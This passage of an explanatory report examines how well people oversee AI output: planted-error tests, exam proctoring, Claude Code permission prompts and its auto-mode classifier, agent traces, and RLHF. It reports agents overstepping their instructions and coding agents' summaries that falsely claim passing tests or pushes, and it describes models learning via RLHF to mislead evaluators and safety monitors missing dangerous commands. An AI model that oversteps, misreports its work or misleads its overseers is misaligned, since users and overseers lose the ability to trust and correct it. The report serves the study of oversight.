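Since the manager doesn't know the catch rate in advance, about 100 planted errors is a safe number. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day would need almost ten working weeks to see that many, and the AI may have changed by then. Ten planted errors are nearly useless for judging an individual, because if the reviewer catches seven, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

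Giving ten reviewers ten planted errors each is enough for a decent estimate of the team's average detection rate, but not enough to identify who is struggling. To measure the effect of a new screen to within ten percentage points, the team would need about 190 planted errors before the change and another 190 after it. Measuring the effect separately for each kind of error multiplies those numbers. The manager should also include outputs known to be correct, as Evans and colleagues did, to measure false alarms.

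The result will probably slightly overstate how well the reviewer usually catches errors. If 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong and the test plants an equal number of errors, the reviewer sees twice as many errors as usual and may object more readily.

### False accusations in an English exam

Duolingo used planted errors to test the proctors of its English exam, which people take online at home. Software analyzes the rhythm of a test taker's typing for signs of copying from another source. It flags about 1% of people who aren't copying, so a human proctor reviews the recording of each flagged session and makes the final decision.

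In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) added false alerts to 170 test sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found a problem. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment couldn't hurt them. The proctors, who didn't know about the experiment, rejected only half of the false alerts.

Their routine scores did not reveal this. ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a Duolingo talk, says the proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. That is possible if most of the alerts in those checks were correct.

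Duolingo then revised its guidelines. The old version told proctors to look for unusual body or eye movements and irregular typing patterns. But typing patterns had triggered the alert in the first place, so a proctor could uphold it on the same evidence. The new version removed typing patterns from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behavior in the video. According to ZenML, the new version also stressed that an alert was only preliminary. A few months later, the researchers repeated the test with 170 other sessions.

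| Alerts that proctors rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Planted false alerts, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
| – American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| – Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| – Indian | 40% | 58% |
| Real alerts | 9% | 13% |

The new guidelines specified the evidence a reviewer had to find, whereas the warnings about AI in earlier experiments were general. They required no change to the software or the screen. But proctors still upheld 29% of the planted alerts. There was also no comparison group, so something else may have changed between the two tests. The nationality figures are based on 15 to 30 test takers per group, and only the improvement for Chinese test takers was statistically significant.

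Belzak and colleagues treat the rise in rejected real alerts as a possible drawback, because some of those alerts were presumably correct. But the whole increase could consist of false accusations that proctors used to uphold. Suppose 18% of real alerts were false, and proctors rejected these as often as the planted ones but never rejected a correct alert. They would then have rejected 0.18 × 50% = 9% of real alerts under the old guidelines and 0.18 × 71% ≈ 13% under the new ones, which matches the observed rates. However, real false alarms may be harder to dismiss than planted ones, because they involve typing that looked odd to the software. Duolingo could check whether proctors now reject more correct alerts by also planting confirmed cases of copying.

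### Tutors who couldn't see their effect

Unlike screeners, who learn at once when they have correctly spotted a test image, many reviewers never learn whether their corrections made any difference. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. Every week, besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five anonymized conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

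After six weeks, tutors described the work as "boring" and "tedious". Seven of the eight were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | How tutors responded |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued it; the work became less monotonous |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued it; it created a sense of community |
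| Inbox with comments on their feedback | Found it useful but wanted comments more often |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on their feedback | Welcomed it but wanted continuous changes |
| Messages to students | Some used it to correct problems directly, but students couldn't reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Discussed it little; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

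The filter was one of the most successful changes, but if tutors choose the conversations that interest them, nobody may read the dull ones, which can contain errors too. A course could assign some conversations at random and let tutors choose the rest.

Even after these changes, tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, because their feedback had changed the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it alter what students saw. A better display would have helped little, since there were almost no changes to show. The course team would have to act on the feedback regularly and then tell tutors what had changed.

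Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show these disagreements and help people discuss them, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the system has to set the standard.

The study examined how tutors experienced the work but didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught, and tutors had used the new interface for only about three weeks. More interesting work may make people more careful, but this study can't show whether it does. Researchers could test this by planting errors, once the course team had decided which answers count as wrong.

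## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Like airport screeners, people who use a coding agent can find themselves checking one harmless request after another in case the next one is dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it edited a file or ran a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of prompts when the article appeared in March 2026, and 97% by August.

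Users' settings are better evidence of how many had stopped reading the prompts, which that rate alone can't show. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic found that many of these rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

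The prompts were also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports from users of agents that work on files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

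Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with its permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The habit was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more problems and see more prompts, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

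### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the test environment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

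The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could the low-prevalence effect. A third possibility is that the late group contained more people who click through quickly, because they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

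It also doesn't report false alarms from this study. Real users reject 3% of prompts, and in an earlier test the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If those were the false alarm rates here, d′ would be about 0.8 for the testers and 3.9 for the classifier. The comparison is very rough because it mixes different people and software versions. But we would expect a low d′ from people who don't read the prompts, since they can't tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

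### How much the human check adds

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers could only improve on the classifier by catching some of the 116 commands it missed, and they caught 6 of those, or 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%).

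It is tempting to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the two miss rates. That gives 0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095, so about 100 dangerous commands should have passed both checks. The true number was 110. Multiplying assumes that the testers were as likely to catch a command the classifier had missed as any other, but they caught 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands are probably harder to recognize as dangerous, for people and software alike. The correct formula is

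share missed by both = share missed by the classifier × share *of those* missed by the person

The mistake looks small here only because the testers caught so few dangerous commands. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70% of dangerous commands overall but only 30% of those that the classifier misses. Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts that 3.3% of dangerous commands get through (0.30 × 0.11). The true figure would be 7.7% (0.70 × 0.11), more than twice as high. An organization that claims two layers of protection therefore needs to test the second layer on the cases that the first layer misses.

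Even the table may overstate how well the combination works, because it pairs decisions that the testers and the classifier made separately. A person who knows that software has already checked a command may look less carefully, as Skitka's students did when they felt they could hand responsibility to the aid.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It advertises in its article that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was or whether the classifier had an advantage on that kind of command.

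The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a year of work. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study caught more cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. Many real users switched the prompts off, which doesn't suggest that they were very vigilant.

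These objections make the 13.6% uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain away a gap of 75 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the study compared the classifier with only one kind of prompt. It supports the conclusion that people reviewing a long run of ordinary prompts are a poor safeguard against obvious dangers, but it can't show how well they would do with a better screen.

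### Better prompts and fewer prompts

A small experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. It studied requests whose danger may not be visible in the request itself. For example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the file's contents are not.

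Each of the 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

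| Screen | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Between the top and bottom rows, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8 and c falls from 0.75 to 0.19, so the better screen seems to have helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones and made them readier to object. Most of the improvement came from showing more of the relevant facts. Unsafe approvals were a further 7.9 points lower, after adjustment, on the last screen, which also connected those facts, than on the one before it. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

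The best screen also took twice as long as the shortest prompt. For a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day, that adds almost half an hour of reading, so it would make sense to reserve this screen for consequential actions. Because half of the requests were unsafe, the experiment can't show whether people would keep reading if only one in a thousand were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying this rate in future studies.

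In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest other changes, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Prompts should show whether an action is reversible. They should also let users reject either a single action or the whole approach behind it, since an agent told only "no" may try the same thing another way. An agent shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. This is a good reason not to offer "don't ask again" after a long run of prompts.

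Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough by itself to help people catch overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a short simulation of one day's tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 60% of the overreach. When a model screened out eight of the harmless actions first, people saw ten prompts and blocked 54%.

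A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision to another prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the task hadn't called for but many people might welcome. A permission study like this therefore measures people's preferences as well as their failures to notice overreach.

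### Approving plans and approving actions

The same users who reject 3% of Claude Code's single actions reject 39% of its plans. Users can approve a plan, edit it, or tell Claude what to change and have it keep planning.

People might review plans more carefully than permission prompts for several reasons. There are fewer plans, so each gets more attention. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most permission prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Plans also arrive at a natural pause, before the user has begun waiting for a result. Objecting to a plan is easy because asking for a revision is an ordinary part of planning, while refusing a command halfway through a task can leave the work stuck.

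People may reject plans more often than actions because plans need changing more often, so the two rates don't show that people are better at catching errors in plans. Suppose reviewers reject 80% of faulty plans and actions, and 1% of sound ones. If 48% of plans and 2.5% of actions were faulty, reviewers would reject 39% of plans and 3% of actions. Many rejected plans may also contain no error, because users often discover what they want by reading a proposal they don't like. To compare how well people catch errors in each, a researcher would have to plant equally serious errors in plans and in single commands, then count how many of those errors people catch.

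Some evidence suggests that people like checking at such points. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checks during an agent's task with a single check at the end, and Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the checks during the task. This preference doesn't show whether they would catch more errors that way.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One plan approval option in Claude Code lets the agent carry out the plan without routine prompts. A user might approve a plan to "clean up old branches" without expecting the agent to delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. Reviewing a plan can help users catch a wrong goal early, but the interface needs a separate check for dangerous steps during execution.

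### What replaced the prompts

In Claude Code, the classifier now does that job. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and has since extended it to sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's riskier actions, including most shell commands. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. The classifier first applies a fast filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Unlike most human reviewers, it doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

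The March version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, so people do catch some dangerous actions that the classifier would allow, although the test with planted commands might suggest otherwise.

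Anthropic also cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. People still get some of the decisions:

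- If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, permission prompts return.
- Users and organizations can require a prompt for particular actions, such as uploading code to a shared repository.
- The classifier can't approve a recognized command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory.

In auto mode, people can now overrule the classifier when it blocks something harmless, but they usually don't see the dangerous commands it allows. In the controlled study, giving up the human check would have let through 6 more commands out of 1,053. The increase could be larger for developers who read their permission prompts carefully, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them.

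Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The August article also recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Although people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands, this advice is reasonable if a prompt that appears only before such a change gets far more attention than the testers gave theirs. The study didn't test that.

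The developer Simon Willison agreed in a blog post that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that it missed and wanted more independent tests. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. This removes the hazard, which comes first in the FDA's order of remedies.

### Whether working with agents weakens oversight

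Approval fatigue may be part of a larger problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies build and deploy agents makes this worse. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. As they do less of the underlying work, they also lose the skill needed to notice mistakes. Bainbridge made a similar argument earlier about factory operators.

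Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired users could weaken oversight further through training. Developers often treat users' approvals as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would reward the model for producing more of it. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed this in an agent.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the short-term part of the argument, but it happened within a session, so it isn't evidence that people lose skill over months. For that claim, the paper relies largely on research into other activities, such as essay writing, and on developers' own accounts. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones do, which suggests that some people move their attention from the prompts to the agent's progress.

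Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy and recommend combining them:

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Ask for the user's own view first; require verification before consequential steps |
| Better-chosen decisions | Set limits within which the agent may act freely; group related actions for review; automate routine checks |
| Monitoring of oversight | Plant known errors; track whether review times fall while approvals stay the same |
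| Training | Practice the task without AI; learn which errors to expect |
| Workload | Enforce breaks; rotate reviewers |
| Roles | Choose qualified reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output |

Auto mode already applies the second remedy by automating routine checks, which leaves people fewer decisions. That makes the friction easier to tolerate. People are unlikely to write down their own view before each of a hundred commands, but they might before the one that changes a production database.

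Anthropic's study also shows that planting errors in an agent's prompts is practical. An employer could do the same to check whether its developers still read their prompts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

Separating roles is the hardest remedy to apply to coding agents, because a developer working alone wants the task finished and is also the only person who can stop the agent. A company can have a second engineer approve production changes, as long as that engineer's targets don't depend on how quickly the changes go through.

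## Checking work that an agent has finished

Permission prompts show people one action at a time, but many users leave an agent to work alone and look at the outcome when they return. They then have the result, the agent's final summary and usually a trace, which records the agent's steps, its stated reasons and screenshots of the pages it visited.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft Research on how well traces help people find mistakes. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, the researchers watched 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once. Participants could read every step, look at screenshots, edit the agent's plan and take over the browser.

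In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six people, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still didn't get the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

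The other tasks went better. People got a wrong result in five of ten attempts to collect recipes and in one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many read the final answer first and opened the trace only if something looked odd. This saves time, but it can miss an estimated ticket price, which looks the same as a real one.

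### Why a reasonable process misleads

A shorter trace might be easier to check, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge finished answers and could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main actions | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
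| Short justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification: requirements for a correct answer, and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The specification did best, but this is weak evidence. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. People also spent longer on those tasks.

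The participants' explanations are more informative than the counts. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process. But an agent can open the right website, find the right page and then read the wrong row of a table, and a flowchart of that run looks the same as one of a successful run.

A reasonable process is good evidence only if wrong answers seldom come from one. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should put the probability that the answer is right at

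(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 72%

Before reviewers looked at the agent's process, the probability that its answer was correct was 70%. A process that looks wrong is more informative than one that looks right, because it lowers that probability to about 54%. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had no step for checking whether the writer of a review had a child. Reviewers can usefully look for missing steps, but they shouldn't be reassured just because the plan makes sense.

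Removing the process altogether also has drawbacks. Some people found the specification hard to follow without knowing how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

### What the trace leaves out

A trace lists what the agent did, but a reviewer may also need to know which sources it never opened, what it failed to find and where it could have chosen differently. One participant complained that people could check only the path the agent had taken. Another preferred the specification because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had been unable to find. In the aquarium example, users would have learned more from the line "youth price not found, estimated instead" than from twenty screenshots of the agent's search.

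The agent's closing summary contains even less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their action logs across 5,851 sessions from real developers. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

A summary doesn't need to list all 59 actions. Omissions are a problem only when they conceal something important, as some do. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running a test. The code may well pass its tests, but nothing in the session shows that it does. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

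Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are. They used a language model to check claims against the logs, but its judgments matched a human coder's on only 56% of a sample, and its errors usually favored the agent. Their count of omitted actions is more reliable, because the same bias would make the summaries look more complete than they were.

They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. A developer who approved the plan may then read a summary that seems to confirm the agent followed it. An incomplete summary isn't a useful warning sign, because summaries were almost as incomplete when developers left the code alone as when they later changed it.

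Many traces also include the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming a less complete guide to what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

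### Listing requirements and assumptions

For their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new screen around the specification. It listed the task's requirements and marked each with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements. Every item linked to the relevant passages and screenshots in the trace.

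Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four on the new screen and four on the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
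| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

People caught errors faster on the new screen. The effect size was −0.65, meaning that the average time fell by 0.65 standard deviations, although the 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes no effect. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (an effect size of 0.18). The whole rise came from two fewer false alarms, and people caught no additional errors.

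Confidence rose most when people missed an error (effect size 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). On the original screen, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. On the new screen, they were about equally confident in both cases, so that safeguard would no longer have worked. People missed only 11 errors on each screen, so a larger study might not find the same pattern.

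The check marks may be to blame. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A working product would also need a model to fill in the list, and that model could make the same mistake. The highlighted route through a maze helped people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments because anyone could see whether it crossed a wall, but a check mark gives people a conclusion without making it easier to verify. A designer could keep the requirements and the links but leave out the check marks, which the researchers did not try.

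Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the screens, one that would show in ordinary use because few people would redo the task.

Other displays help people work through a trace faster. Eight people who tested *AgentGUI* (2026) took 90 seconds per question about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds on an existing dashboard. But the test measured how well they understood the trace, and people can understand what an agent did without noticing that the agent made a mistake.

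### When a diagram reveals the error

The flowchart did worst in Microsoft's comparison, but another kind of diagram helped people. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph of the agent's operations. Arrows show which data went where, and users can open any step to see its inputs and outputs.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs, all of which contained an error. They judged 15 of 23 runs correctly with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

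| Error | Caught without graph | Caught with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books not saved to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Fictional place in a CV accepted as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph seems to have helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In the book task, one participant noticed that the graph was missing a third branch. The graph was less useful for the fictional place, because the agent had carried out the right step but got the wrong answer.

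In the first two rows, the mistake was in the prompt that the agent followed. A trace can show that an agent did what the user wrote, but the user still has to compare the result with what they wanted.

How people checked also mattered. Those who looked only at the output judged 1 of 10 runs correctly. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the task had worked. People who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, judged 17 of 23 correctly. However, participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have done better with any method.

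A more serious limitation of the experiment is that every run contained an error, so a participant who called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues therefore can't show whether the graph helped people recognize errors or just made them more suspicious.

### Activity and diagnostic evidence

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded how the participants checked the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them but contained a silent defect in the other two.

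One task was to add up each gym member's bill from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, when it should have subtracted them. Suppose a programmer tries three tests:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
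| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Someone who runs only the first two tests sees two correct results but learns nothing about refunds. Only the third test is diagnostic, meaning that its result depends on whether the defect is there. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not expose the defect either.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in 71 tasks with a silent defect:

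| What people did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further tasks, people fixed the defect without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in many tasks they checked nothing related to what could go wrong. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file, ran the code and sent the agent three questions is therefore poor evidence of oversight. People usually recognized the defect once they had evidence that exposed it.

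After three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had worked. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterward. They were no more likely to make extra checks after the feedback (about 92% both times), but they recognized 54% of the defects, up from 31%. This suggests that feedback helped people check the right things. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the study had no group without feedback.

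The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged gym classes when one ended just as the next began. A test with two back-to-back classes would have exposed the merging defect. With 11 or 12 people per defect, these rates are rough. The tasks were also much shorter than most real programming work.

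Even if the agent writes the tests, someone still has to judge whether they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what the code should do that a computer can check. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations gave no overall benefit.

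### Confidence, thoroughness and recent failures

The programmers in Dissanayake's study were confident about most of the defects they missed. Their confidence ratings were barely higher for defects they fixed, averaging 4.3 in the first half compared with 4.1 for those they missed. Seeing their own results did not clearly improve how well their confidence matched their success in the second half.

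Asking people how thoroughly they checked was more informative. They rated their thoroughness at 4.1 on average when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point higher on the one they caught. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally gave high ratings did not spend more time checking than others. A manager could ask reviewers whether they checked an item more or less carefully than usual, although they may answer less honestly when their manager reads the answers.

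People also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, but if an employer set a minimum review time, reviewers could meet it by leaving the window open.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task in which the code had failed its checks, but only one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that one success was enough to end it.

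I am cautious about this explanation, because the lower figure comes from only six people. It is also lower than we would expect if the failure's effect had simply worn off, since people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in each half. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but it is at least as likely that these six people were unlucky or less skilled.

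Programming skill made a difference. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%, but the beginners' confidence was not proportionately lower. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so an employer shouldn't assume that someone who uses agents every day is good at checking the agents' work.

Most failures occurred before people had any evidence of the defect, so Dissanayake and colleagues propose that interfaces show what the passed checks cover and highlight untested requirements. In the billing task, a line reading "refunds: not tested" would have pointed people to the right test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest marking a claim such as "All tests pass" when the log contains no action that could have verified it. Neither group tested its proposal.

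Both proposals highlight gaps, so they may be less likely to create false confidence than a column of green check marks. Ordinary software can search a log for a test run, but deciding whether a test covers a requirement is harder and would probably require another AI model, whose judgment the reviewer would also have to check.

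## AI critics that help people judge AI output

The line "refunds: not tested" helps a programmer who knows how a refund should change the total. But reviewers increasingly face work they could not have done themselves, such as a program in an unfamiliar field or an answer drawn from sources they have no time to read. They can't interpret the evidence, even when the interface presents it clearly. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* try to give such reviewers a second AI that looks for faults, collects evidence or argues the other side.

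### What training on approval can do

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve some wrong answers, training rewards those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

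| Task, and what the training rewarded | Catch rate before and after RLHF | Wrong evaluations before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
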